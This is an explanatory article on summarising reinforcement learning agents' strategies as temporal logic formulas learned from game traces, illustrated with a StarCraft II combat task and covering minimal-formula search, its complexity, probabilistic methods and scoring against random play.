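# Describing the strategies of reinforcement learning agents with logical formulas over game features

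## Policies, traces and temporal logic, with a StarCraft II example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens there, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. Such agents have mastered Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, but training does not produce a description of how they play.

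One line of research tries to explain an agent's strategy from the outside. Researchers record the agent's games as sequences of facts that a player would recognise (aircraft are alive, the enemy base has defenders, the tanks are attacking), then search for logical formulas over those facts that describe what the agent does. Most of the formulas belong to temporal logic, a family of logics with operators for "eventually", "always", "next" and "until". The most detailed study of this approach in a game is *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022). In it, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues at the research institute SRI International applied the approach to a combat task in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies of different unit types fight over a map. They chose temporal logic because people can turn its formulas, unlike a network's weights, into short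 sentences, carry them over to other environments and join them into larger strategies.

### Why a policy network is hard to read

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) separates deterministic policies, which give one action for each situation, from stochastic policies, which give every action a probability. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe the research interface they built for the game and the stochastic policies they trained. At time step t, their agent receives an observation s_t, picks an action a_t with probability π_θ(a_t | s_t), and then receives a reward r_t, where θ is the weights of the neural network that computes the probabilities. An episode is one run from the starting position to the end of the game.

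Everything such an agent has learned is stored in θ, and even a small θ is a long list of weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained policies for Atari games with 13,586 weights each. Anyone with the weights can compute what the network will do in a given position, but this does not reveal the pattern across positions.

Language models can now sometimes extract meaning from such a list. Kundu pasted the weights as text into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, which named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts without a list of candidates. It always identified Pong and Freeway but never Ms. Pac-Man, and its successes on Pong and Breakout relied heavily on remembered facts about which byte of the console's memory holds what. On simple control tasks it was right in 7 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 20 in a second version of the test. Naming the game is also far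 from describing how the agent plays it. Crayton (2026) came closer to that in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, where a language model recovered the whole program behind a policy for a repeated game in 62 of 66 replies, from networks with 1,218 weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested image classifiers about a hundred times larger. The model did accurate arithmetic on the outermost layers and made guesses based on familiar datasets, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation in between.

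Other researchers run the network and examine its internals. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a Pong policy whose sparse connections showed that it relied on the opponent's position, a weakness if the opponent changes how it plays. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, notes that most such work finds particular mechanisms rather than the whole learned algorithm.

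Sequeira and colleagues' method needs only recordings of an agent's behaviour, not its weights, so it applies equally to a neural network, a hand-written program or an agent of unknown construction. But recordings show only what the agent did, so a description that fits them may still be wrong about why.

### One decision or a whole strategy

Much of the work on explaining these agents concerns single decisions. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced one action. *STACHE* (2025) contrasts such local methods with global ones, which replace or summarise the entire policy, often with a decision tree or a short program. In StarCraft, a saliency map for step 40 might help explain why the troops are moving towards an enemy building by highlighting that building. It would not show that the agent habitually captures the building to gain aircraft and then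 uses them to finish the game.

Saulières sorted the literature by what each method explains and counted 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Temporal formulas fall somewhat between the policy and sequence groups. Each formula is true or false of one sequence, but researchers look for formulas that hold across many sequences and offer the result as a description of the policy. Sequeira and colleagues justify describing policies partly by citing a 2018 user study in which people preferred explanations of policies to explanations of single actions.

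### The combat task

In the task of Sequeira and colleagues, the agent commands the Friendly force, which starts at the bottom of the map with either Marines or Marauders, two kinds of infantry, in whatever number a fixed budget buys. Its primary objective is to destroy the enemy's Command Center, a building at the top. In half of the games, two siege tanks, which are long-range artillery, guard the Command Center. Also in half of the games, enemy reinforcements appear near it at some point between steps 20 and 100.

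Three lanes lead up the map. Impassable terrain blocks each of them with probability one half, independently of the others, so in one game out of eight there is no ground route at all. Halfway up the left and right lanes, on the near side of any terrain, stand two secondary objectives. Each is a building with an enemy formation beside it. Once the defenders are dead the building disappears and, in most cases, reinforcements for the agent take its place:

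- Barracks give more Marines or Marauders.
- A Factory gives siege tanks.
- An Engineering Bay gives nothing.
- A Starport gives Banshees, which are aircraft.

Banshees fly over terrain, and the designers gave the enemy no unit that can hit them. An agent that captures the Starport can therefore use them to destroy the Command Center on any map, and when all three lanes are closed, this is the only way to do it. Each game includes two of the four buildings. If the draw is uniform, the Starport is missing from half of the games, and about one game in sixteen is impossible to win because it has neither a Starport nor an open lane.

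At every step the agent gives one order to each unit type, rather than to each unit. A joint action is a tuple of four orders, for Banshees, Marauders, Marines and siege tanks, and orders to types the agent does not have are ignored. An order can send units to a cell of a coarse 4-by-6 grid without engaging enemies, send them there while fighting any enemies they meet, send them against the closest enemy of a chosen type, or leave them idle. The agent earns a large reward for destroying the Command Center and smaller ones for destroying enemy units. It loses points for each of its own units destroyed, in proportion to the unit's cost, and one point per step. The episode ends when the Command Center falls, when the agent has no units left, or after 250 steps.

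The design makes different strategies sensible in different games. When the centre lane is open and the Command Center is undefended, which happens in about one game in four, a direct attack is enough. If the Command Center is defended, the agent may first need to fetch reinforcements, which may mean a detour from the only open lane.

The trained agent receives the map as a grid in which each cell lists the properties of the unit there. Its network is a modified version of one that Vinyals and colleagues proposed, built from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the grid. For each unit type, it produces probabilities for the kind of order, the destination and the type of enemy to pursue. If the agent has a plan such as "take the Starport, then send in the aircraft", the plan is visible only in the sequence of orders over dozens of steps, because no output of the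 network corresponds to it.

### From an episode to a trace

A trace records the feature values at each time step of one episode. In the notation of Sequeira and colleagues, a feature f takes the value 0 or 1, an observation o assigns a value to every feature, and a trace is a finite sequence τ = (o_1, …, o_n). The features are high-level, such as "the Friendly force has aircraft", and a hand-written program computes them from the game's data. Traces vary in length because episodes do, but the set of features stays the same.

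Here is an invented trace of six steps with three features. AirPresent is 1 when the agent has aircraft, TargetCC is 1 when its units are targeting the Command Center, and CCPresent is 1 while the Command Center stands.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirPresent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TargetCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCPresent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

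The aircraft arrive at step 3, the attack starts at step 4, and the Command Center is gone at step 6, which ends the game.

### Four operators on a finite trace

The simplest formulas are the features themselves, joined by NOT, AND, OR and "implies" (written →). Temporal operators make the truth of a formula at one step depend on other steps. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, take "next" and "until" as basic and derive the rest. For formulas φ and ψ:

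- X(φ), "next", is true at step t if a step t+1 exists and φ is true there.
- U(φ, ψ), "until", is true at step t if ψ is true at t or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from t up to, but not including, that one.
- F(φ), "eventually", is true at step t if φ is true at t or at some later step. It abbreviates U(True, φ).
- G(φ), "always", is true at step t if φ is true at t and at every later step of the trace. It abbreviates NOT F(NOT φ).

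A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step.

On the six-step trace, F(NOT CCPresent) is true because CCPresent is 0 at step 6. This formula means that the Command Center is gone at some point. G(TargetCC) means that the agent targets the Command Center at every step, which is false because TargetCC is 0 at steps 1 to 3. U(NOT TargetCC, AirPresent) means that the agent does not target the Command Center until it has aircraft, which is true.

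Temporal logic originally dealt with infinite sequences, but a game ends. The last step of a trace has no next step, so under the definition above X(φ) is false there for every φ, even one that is always true. A weaker version of "next" is always true at the last step, as *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) points out. Some familiar formulas also change their meaning. G(F(a)) means that a happens infinitely often on an infinite sequence, but only that a is true at the last step on a finite trace. This is because F(a) must hold at the last step, which requires a to be true there, and F(a) then holds at every earlier step too. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats the general warning that directly nested operators are of little interest on finite traces. The definition of X in Sequeira and colleagues doesn't cover the last step, so a reader who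 wants to reproduce their verdicts exactly has to choose a convention.

### Time limits and soft operators

"Eventually" covers the whole rest of the game, which is often too loose. Metric temporal logic adds intervals, counted from the current step. F[a,b](φ) is true at step t if φ is true at some step from t+a to t+b, and G[a,b](φ) is true if φ is true at all of them. For example, G[0,2](TargetCC) is true if TargetCC is true at the current step and the next two. An interval on "until" limits when its second condition must come true.

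With intervals it becomes possible to link a situation to the response that follows it. Take

F(AirPresent AND X(G[0,2](TargetCC))).

G[0,2](TargetCC) is true at step 4 because TargetCC is 1 at steps 4, 5 and 6, so X(G[0,2](TargetCC)) is true at step 3. AirPresent is also 1 at step 3, so the part inside F is true there, and the whole formula is true of the trace. The formula means that at some point the agent has aircraft and, starting at the next step, targets the Command Center for three steps in a row. Only step 3 clearly satisfies the part inside F, because at step 4 the three-step window would cover steps 5, 6 and 7, and the trace ends at step 6. If the Command Center had fallen one step sooner and ended the game at step 5, the result would have depended on how one treats a window that extends past the end of the trace. This can matter in practice because success ends the episode and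 may cut short the behaviour that the formula describes.

A more serious problem with using G for real agents is that a single exception makes G(a) false of a trace, even if the agent performs action a 95% of the time and "always a" ought to be a fair description of it. If each step is an independent draw, a run of 20 steps by such an agent satisfies G(a) with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 steps the probability is about 0.6%, and for 200 steps it is under one in twenty thousand. Stochastic policies produce such exceptions, and Sequeira and colleagues found in early trials that some formulas were hard to satisfy for this reason.

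Their remedy is the soft operator, which requires its condition to hold for only a stated share r of the time steps. G[r](φ) is true if φ holds for at least a share r of the steps, and G[a,b;r](φ) applies the same test within an interval. In a soft "until", the first condition must hold for at least a share r of the steps before the second comes true. F has no soft version because it already requires only one step. On the six-step trace, TargetCC is 1 at three steps, so the 50% version of "always", G[0.5](TargetCC), is true, meaning that the agent goes for the Command Center at least half of the time. The 60% version would be false.

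The soft operator does not capture the order of steps. G[0.5](TargetCC) would also hold if the agent had attacked for three steps and then stopped, or had attacked at every other step. In short windows, the soft operator is equivalent to the strict one for every share that Sequeira and colleagues tried in their search. The lowest was 0.7, and a single exception in a three-step window leaves only 67%.

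The satisfaction rate of a formula is the share of traces in a set that satisfy it. If 700 games out of 1,000 satisfy F(NOT CCPresent), its satisfaction rate is 0.7, however long the Command Center stood in each game. This is different from the share of steps within a trace. Sequeira and colleagues use the same name for both, but their scoring of formulas relies on the share of traces. A program can compute this share by evaluating the formula backwards from the last step of each trace. The work grows in proportion to the number of formulas, the number of traces and their average length, which makes a search through many candidates feasible.

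### Robustness

Robustness measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates a formula, which a true-or-false verdict does not show. It is positive if the formula is true, negative if it is false, and near zero if a small change would reverse the verdict. It is computed from numerical quantities. For example, if d is the distance between two forces as a fraction of the greatest distance on the board, the condition d ≤ 0.1 has robustness 0.1 − d at each step. NOT reverses the sign, AND takes the smaller of two values, and OR takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over the steps, and F takes the largest.

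Suppose the distances over three steps are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07. The values of 0.1 − d are then −0.20, −0.08 and 0.03. "Eventually close" has robustness 0.03, so the trace only just satisfies it, and "always close" has robustness −0.20. Sequeira and colleagues turn every feature into a true-or-false one before they search, which leaves no such margin to measure, and they do not use robustness. Robustness is more useful to methods that improve a formula or a policy by small adjustments, because it changes gradually instead of jumping between true and false.

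### Formulas and if-then rules

To have an agent whose strategy they knew in advance, Sequeira and colleagues also wrote one by hand. This expert goes down a list at each step and follows the first rule that applies:

1. If the centre lane is open and the Command Center is undefended, attack the Command Center.
2. If there are Banshees, attack the Command Center with the Banshees alone.
3. If there is a Starport and the Friendly force is stronger than its defenders, attack the Starport.
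4. If there is a clear path to the Command Center and the force is stronger than the defenders there, attack the Command Center.
5. If some secondary objective has weaker defenders than the force, attack that objective.
6. Otherwise do nothing.

A list like this is a policy, because it gives an action for the present situation and a computer can use it to play the game. A temporal formula describes a property of a stretch of play, and can express order, duration and what an action led to. A computer cannot play the game from a formula such as F(NOT CCPresent), because the formula does not specify which actions would bring about the result.

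An if-then rule can sit inside a temporal operator. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that must satisfy G(low → X(charge)), which means that whenever the battery is low, the robot charges at the next step. The counterpart for the six-step trace is G(AirPresent → X(TargetCC)), or "whenever the agent has aircraft, it targets the Command Center at the next step". The rule holds at steps 3, 4 and 5. At step 6 the agent has aircraft but there is no next step, so the formula is true under the weak reading of X but false under the strict one, even though the agent played flawlessly.

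Another weakness of formulas of this shape is that they are true of every trace in which the condition never occurs, so an agent that plays too badly to capture a Starport satisfies the aircraft formula in every game. The earlier formula with F and AND avoids this problem because it is false unless aircraft appear and the attack follows. But it is much weaker, because one occurrence is enough and the agent may ignore its aircraft for the rest of the game. A single rule from the expert's list also does not translate directly. "Whenever there is a Starport and the force is stronger than its defenders, attack the Starport" is false of the expert, because in some of those situations rule 1 or rule 2 applies first.

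Most work that combines temporal logic with reinforcement learning starts from a formula. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), for example, the formula F(A AND X(F(B AND X(F(C))))) AND G(NOT D) tasks the agent with reaching A, later B, and later still C, without ever entering D. Describing an agent's strategy goes in the opposite direction, from traces to a formula. This is difficult because any set of traces satisfies a huge number of formulas, most of them trivial, and researchers hold four different views about which one describes the strategy.

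### Four views of the right description

On the first view, the right formula is the shortest one that fits the agent's traces. Sequeira and colleagues prefer the formula that best separates the agent's traces from those of a random agent. On a third view, the formula is a goal, and the test is whether a new policy trained to pursue it acts like the original agent. On the fourth, the policy matters more than its traces, and researchers distil it into a readable substitute that imitates its choices. Saulières lists 34 works that build such substitutes, half of which use decision trees.

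## The shortest formula that fits the traces

Suppose a researcher has two sets of recorded games, called traces. The positive traces come from the agent, and the negative traces show some contrasting behaviour. A formula is consistent with the two sets if it is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Usually many formulas are consistent, and under the first view the researcher chooses the shortest.

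There are good reasons to choose the shortest formula that fits every trace. Requiring an exact fit removes the need for a scoring rule. Anyone with the traces can check the fit, and a single misclassified game refutes the formula. Short formulas are easier to read, and they are also less likely to fit by luck, because there are fewer of them. An estimate in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) implies about 9 million formulas of size 10 (formulas with ten features and operators in total) and over 900 trillion of size 20. If a formula with no connection to the agent had an independent one-half chance of classifying each trace correctly, it would get 40 traces right about once in a trillion times. The expected number of lucky fits would then be about 0.00001 among formulas of size 10 and over 800 among those of size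 20. Real traces are not this random, but the calculation shows roughly why a short formula that correctly classifies every game in a large set deserves some trust.

Neider and Gavran showed in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) that a formula consistent with the traces is easy to find if its size is unlimited, but that such a formula is useless. For each pair of one positive and one negative trace, a statement describes the first difference between them, with the right number of X operators in front to reach the step where it occurs. Joining these statements with AND over all negative traces, and then with OR over all positive ones, gives a consistent formula. With 1,000 games on each side, it contains a million statements and amounts to a list of the differences. Neider and Gavran therefore look for a consistent formula of minimal size.

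The six-step StarCraft trace can serve as a positive example, and the negative example can be a hypothetical game in which the agent attacks the Command Center with infantry from the first step, never has aircraft and never succeeds. No formula of size 1 separates these two games. Exactly two formulas of size 2 do: F(AirPresent), and NOT TargetCC, which means that the agent is not attacking at the first step. F(AirPresent) looks like part of a strategy, while NOT TargetCC may only reflect when the attack happened to start. Both are minimal, so either satisfies Neider and Gavran's criterion. A second negative example, in which the agent waits for a few steps and then attacks without aircraft, rules out NOT TargetCC.

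### Finding the formula with a constraint solver

Neider and Gavran turn the search into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of constraints. For a given size n, they number the parts of the unknown formula from 1 to n, with the whole formula as part n. Some variables record which feature or operator each part is, and others record which smaller parts it contains. The rest record whether each part is true at each step of each trace. The constraints encode the definitions of the operators and require part n to be true at the first step of every positive trace and false at the first step of every negative one.

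For F(AirPresent), part 1 is AirPresent and part 2 is F applied to part 1. On the six-step trace, part 1 has the truth values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Part 2 is 1 at every step, so the requirement at step 1 holds.

The algorithm starts with formulas of size n = 1 and raises n until the solver finds one that fits the traces. The first formula found is minimal because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The researcher does not have to supply templates, and can make the solver produce other formulas that fit.

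This method scales poorly to long games. Neider and Gavran tested it on 192 artificial samples with traces of length ten, and it frequently timed out when a sample contained more than about 2,000 steps in total. About ten games of StarCraft II contain that many steps, since the agent trained by Sequeira and colleagues played for an average of 214 steps per game. The bound on the size of the SAT problem also grows with the cube of the trace length, so a trace 20 times as long can make its share of the problem 8,000 times as large.

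A second algorithm by Neider and Gavran is faster but does not guarantee a minimal formula. It runs the first algorithm on small subsets of the traces until the resulting formulas together separate every positive trace from every negative one, then combines these formulas in a decision tree. With the best settings, none of the 192 runs timed out, and the average run took 21 seconds. The formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the minimal ones, though about 70% were the same size.

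Neider and Gavran also applied the exact method to leader election in Zookeeper, a system that coordinates groups of computers. Three nodes exchange messages to agree on a leader, but with unlucky timing they commit to different ones. The positive examples were 20 runs that ended in disagreement, the negative examples were 20 that did not, and there were twelve features. The method returned U(NOT recv(2,1), comm(1)), a short and useful explanation of the failure, which means that node 1 had received no message from node 2 before it committed to a leader. But the 40 runs were reorderings of only two message schedules, so the contrast between positive and negative examples was far cleaner than it would be between two sets of StarCraft games.

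### How hard the search is

A program can also search without a solver by listing formulas in order of size and testing each one. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) describes the simplest version, which stores the truth value of every formula at every step of every trace and computes the values of a longer formula from those of its parts. The running time is proportional to the number and length of the traces but exponential in the size of the formula. Raha and colleagues estimate that the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each added symbol, and faster when there are many features.

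This is probably unavoidable in general. Mascle and colleagues extended a 2021 conference paper by Fijalkow and Lagarde to all languages built from F, G, X, AND and OR, without "until" or negation. They proved that deciding whether a consistent formula of a given size exists is NP-complete if the language contains X with AND, X with OR, F with AND, or G with OR. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even for traces over an alphabet of two or three symbols. For a fixed alphabet, the problem is easy in languages without any of these pairs, but those languages cannot express even "aircraft, and later an attack".

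One proof of the problem's difficulty uses a case where each of the agent's games contains a different handful of notable events and the negative game contains none of them. The shortest formula of the form F(e1 OR e2 OR …) that is true of all the agent's games uses the smallest set of events that includes at least one from every game. Finding that set is a classic hard problem called hitting set. The proof works only if the number of possible events is unlimited.

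Accepting a nearly minimal formula makes the search easier only in some cases. For formulas with just X and AND, a fast algorithm finds one at most three times the minimal size. Mascle and colleagues correct the 2021 paper's claim that the best possible factor here was log n for n traces. For formulas with F and AND over an unlimited alphabet, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below about ln n unless P = NP.

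These theorems concern the worst case and formulas that may grow with the data. They matter less for describing agents, because few people would read a formula of size 40. Enumerating formulas up to a small fixed size takes time proportional to the amount of data, although with dozens of features, enumeration is slow even under a small limit.

Raha and colleagues' algorithm does not guarantee the shortest formula. It enumerates only "directed" formulas, which fix the order in which conditions occur, and then joins them with AND and OR. If it runs out of time, it can usually still return a formula that fits the traces. Their example is a robot that must visit an office and then a waste container. The formula F(office AND F(X(container))) separates a good run from one in the wrong order. Given two more bad runs, in which the robot crosses a wet area, the algorithm adds AND G(NOT wet).

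### Noisy traces and missing negative examples

A stochastic policy will sometimes produce a game that does not fit an otherwise good description. Raha and colleagues handle this by looking for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share ε of the traces. This also protects against mislabeled traces.

It does not help much when the traces themselves contain errors, for example because a sensor failed. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with the group of all possible traces that differ from it in at most k feature values. The formula must then classify at least one trace in each group correctly, again with some tolerance for error. For k = 1, the six-step trace, with its 18 values, yields a group of 19. A game of 200 steps with the 51 features of Sequeira and colleagues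 would yield 10,201, so using the method requires a good idea of where the errors are.

The results so far are modest. Across ten tests, Fahim and colleagues' method never recovered the true formula, though it often came closer than older methods. In one set of tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three tests out of four, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. It took up to 73 seconds, while the older methods always took less than ten. The problem is smaller for video games, since a program can usually compute the features from exact game data.

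Having no negative examples is worse than having noisy ones, because a formula that is true of everything, such as TargetCC OR NOT TargetCC, then fits the traces. So does any single feature that is on at the start of every trace. Methods that learn from positive examples alone need another way to favour informative formulas, and could, for instance, choose the formula that admits the fewest other traces. Raha and colleagues list several methods that learn from positive examples alone, based on Bayesian inference or deep learning.

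### PriTL: formulas for whole policies

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) deals with randomness more directly. Its tool, PriTL, compares policies instead of individual games. Once the policy is fixed, the environment moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, which makes it a Markov chain. PriTL takes the Markov chains of desirable policies as positive examples and those of undesirable policies as negative examples. It searches for formulas such as P>0.9[φ], which is true of a policy if its runs satisfy φ with probability above 0.9.

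PriTL first enumerates temporal formulas by size and by nesting depth, the number of temporal operators inside one another. F(p AND F(q)) has size 5 and depth 2. Roy and colleagues limited the depth to 2 in their experiments because people find deeply nested formulas hard to interpret. The enumeration skips duplicates such as F(F(p)), which is equivalent to F(p).

For each remaining formula, a model checker computes the probability that each policy's Markov chain satisfies the formula. If the lowest probability among the positive policies exceeds the highest among the negative ones by more than 0.05, the formula separates the two groups, and PriTL sets the threshold halfway between those two probabilities.

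Formulas that fail this test may still be useful in combination. In the set-cover step, PriTL gives each of them the threshold that classifies the most policies correctly. It scores each formula by how many policies it classifies correctly, with a penalty for size. It then joins the ten best formulas to the others with AND and OR.

Roy and colleagues' introductory example is an agent that should fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on a decoration. The floor near the coffee is slippery, so the outcome is partly random. A formula that fits the good policy but neither of two bad ones is

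P≥0.9[F(coffee AND F(office))] AND P≥0.9[G(NOT decoration)].

Without the margin of 0.05, PriTL could describe the good policy by its slightly higher risk of never reaching the office. In an example from Roy and colleagues, the good policy reaches the office with probability 0.94, because its route is more slippery, and the bad ones reach it with probabilities 1 and 0.95. The formula G(NOT office), "the agent never reaches the office", then has probability 0.06 for the good policy and 0 and 0.05 for the bad ones.

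A preference for short formulas can leave out part of what a policy does. Suppose one bad policy skips the coffee, and the other fetches it but steps on the decoration on the way to the office. Then a formula of size 5 that combines F(coffee) with G(NOT decoration) separates the policies as well as the formula of size 8 above, and the search would never reach the longer one. The description would omit delivery because all three policies usually end up at the office.

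Something similar happened in Roy and colleagues' case study on learned policies, which used Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid of slippery ice with two camps (a and b) and several holes (h). For each test, they trained ten policies on a full task and ten on tasks that lacked part of it.

| Full task | Task of the negative policies | Learned formula | Size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(a) AND G(NOT h) | F(a) | P>0.76[G(NOT h)] | 2 | 1.77 |
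| F(a) AND G(NOT h) | F(a), or G(NOT h) | P>0.76[U(NOT h, a)] | 3 | 3.39 |
| F(G(a)) AND G(NOT h) | F(a) AND G(NOT h) | P>0.49[F(G(a))] or P>0.49[G(F(a))] | 3 | 4.93 |
| G(F(a)) AND G(F(NOT a)) AND G(NOT h) | F(G(a)) AND G(NOT h) | P>0.5[G(F(NOT a))] | 3 | 3.9 |
| F(a) AND F(b) AND G(NOT h) | F(a) AND G(NOT h), or F(b) AND G(NOT h) | P>0.5[F(a)] AND P>0.99[F(b)] | 5 | 24.1 |

The formulas are short, the search is fast, and each formula identifies something that the negative policies lacked. However, none of them states the full task. The first leaves out the camp and the last the holes. The formulas describe the difference between two groups of policies, which is PriTL's purpose, but they only partly explain what the agent is trying to do.

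In a second set of tests, Roy and colleagues compared good and mediocre policies for the same task. For the task "a, and later b", PriTL returned a formula with just F(b) from ten policies, and one with F(a) and F(b) from larger samples. It never returned a formula that required a to come before b, presumably because the order wasn't needed to separate the good policies from the mediocre ones.

Roy and colleagues also compared two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. For the larger instances, PriTL found no formula that separates the versions by the required margin. Because its search is exhaustive, no such formula exists with a single probability threshold, up to size 6 and depth 2. Methods that score formulas on sampled games cannot guarantee this.

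PriTL is hard to use on StarCraft II mainly because it needs the environment's transition probabilities. The policies in each Frozen Lake test had between about 900 and 3,200 states in total. In StarCraft II the state includes the position and health of every unit, and only the game engine determines what happens next. A researcher would have to build a simplified model first, and the formulas would then describe the agent's behaviour in that model.

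### Telling rival formulas apart

Several minimal formulas may fit the same traces, as F(AirPresent) and NOT TargetCC did in the two-game example. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, settle such ties by collecting more examples. Their program keeps all formulas, up to a size limit, that fit the traces so far. It picks two of them, constructs a trace that satisfies only one, and has a teacher label that trace as acceptable or not. Either label eliminates one of the two formulas. For the two StarCraft formulas, such a trace would be a game in which the agent first waits and then attacks without aircraft.

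Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target formulas, starting from ten labelled traces each time. When the program compared all rivals, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. Even with up to 5.1 million candidates, it needed an average of only 6.2 further labels when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a particular environment. Correct hints from the teacher about the kind of requirement saved up to 16% of the labels, but when the program used incorrect hints to exclude candidates, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs.

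These tests were favourable because the teacher was a program that knew the target and the learner knew the target's size to within one. In one run, raising the size limit from 8 to 9 produced 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. Using the method to describe an agent would also require someone to label the traces. A policy cannot be used to classify traces as acceptable or not, but a researcher could set up the disputed situation and watch what the agent does. Roy and Huang did not try this, and it seems to me the most promising use of their idea here.

 

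Because the traces are restricted to possible games, the shortest formula can omit anything that the rules of the game guarantee. In one test environment, a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them. The taxi cannot deliver a passenger who never got in, so F(delivered) and F(picked up AND F(delivered)) are true of exactly the same possible games.

### Trivial formulas

The shortest formula that fits the traces can be trivial when some conditions hold at the start of every game, as in the StarCraft II task. Every map in that task starts with an enemy Command Center, so CCPresent is 1 at step 1 of the six-step trace and of every other game. The one-symbol formula CCPresent is therefore true of all of them. No formula is shorter, but it gives no information about the agent because it holds whatever the agent does.

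This objection is hard to answer when the formula is learned from positive examples alone, but negative examples weaken it considerably. If they come from a different agent playing the same task, CCPresent is true of them as well, so it is not consistent and the search continues to other formulas.

However, the formula now depends on the negative examples, and a poor choice of them makes it trivial again. If the positive examples are games that the agent won and the negative ones are games that it lost, F(NOT CCPresent) separates them perfectly, but it only restates the definition of winning. Neider and Gavran had the same problem with the leader election. They had to leave some information out of the features to avoid "stating the obvious", namely that two nodes had committed to different leaders.

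Using a random agent's games as the negative traces avoids that problem but makes exact consistency very hard to achieve. In 1,000 games each, Sequeira and colleagues' trained agent destroyed the Command Center 13% of the time and the random agent 4% of the time. F(NOT CCPresent) is therefore false of about 870 positive traces and true of about 40 negative ones. It misclassifies about 45% of the games, barely better than the 50% for a formula that is always true, even though the trained agent wins about three times as often. A search for a consistent formula would leave out winning and return a formula for whatever detail happened to separate the two sets, if there was one. Sequeira and colleagues instead compare how often a formula is true of each agent's games.

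## The formula that best separates the agent from random play

The trained StarCraft II agent orders units to target an enemy in 64% of time steps, compared with 69% for an agent that picks every order at random. Enemy units lose health in 18% of the trained agent's steps and 15% of the random agent's. Much of what is true of one agent's games is true of any agent's, because it follows from the rules, the map and the available orders. On the second view, a formula reveals a purpose only if the agent satisfies it far more often than a random agent does.

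Sequeira and colleagues see distinguishing intended behaviour from accidental correlation as the core of the problem. They contrast their method with a 2015 tool by Lemieux and colleagues, which fills in formula templates from software logs. That tool allows exceptions but cannot detect when a regularity would have appeared anyway.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) raises the same problem for policies trained to satisfy a formula. Such a policy may succeed because the environment leaves no alternative, or because the situation the formula covers never comes up. In one example, two eight-step routes lead to a goal, and the formula includes the rule that an agent that steps on an activation square must later visit a reset square. One route visits both squares, and the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula, but the rule made a difference only on the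 first. Bacchiani detects this by rewriting the formula as if a reset could never happen. Only the second route satisfies the rewritten formula.

Comparing the agent with random play filters out all results that the environment forces, because the random agent gets them too. It also filters out most rules that are true only because their condition never occurs. A random agent rarely meets the condition either, so it satisfies the rule about as often as the trained agent does.

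### Deriving the score

Sequeira and colleagues took their score from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a paper on how robots could learn tasks by watching someone perform them. Given a set of demonstrations, its method searches for the formula that the demonstrator was most probably trying to satisfy. This requires a model of how someone trying to satisfy a given formula behaves.

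Let p be the share of the demonstrator's traces that satisfy a formula, and q the share for an agent that acts at random. Many probability distributions over traces have the satisfaction rate p. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that is least committed to anything beyond the stated facts. Here the stated facts are the environment's dynamics and the rate p. The result is simple because a formula is either true or false of a trace:

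- A trace that satisfies the formula is p/q times as probable as under random play.
- A trace that violates it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable as under random play.

With p = 0.72 and q = 0.04, each satisfying trace is 18 times as probable as under random play, and each violating trace is about 0.29 times as probable. In this model, the demonstrator succeeds more often than a random agent, but its successes and failures each look like those of a random agent. No skilled player behaves like this, but the model has the advantage of attributing nothing to the demonstrator except the formula under test.

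The next step is to compute how probable the recorded traces are if the demonstrator was pursuing the formula. Suppose that k out of N independent traces satisfy it. The logarithm of their joint probability is then

constant + k ln(p/q) + (N − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The constant is the log-probability that random play would have produced the same traces. It is the same for every formula, so it drops out of the comparison. If the sample is representative, k is about pN, and the rest equals N times

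D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

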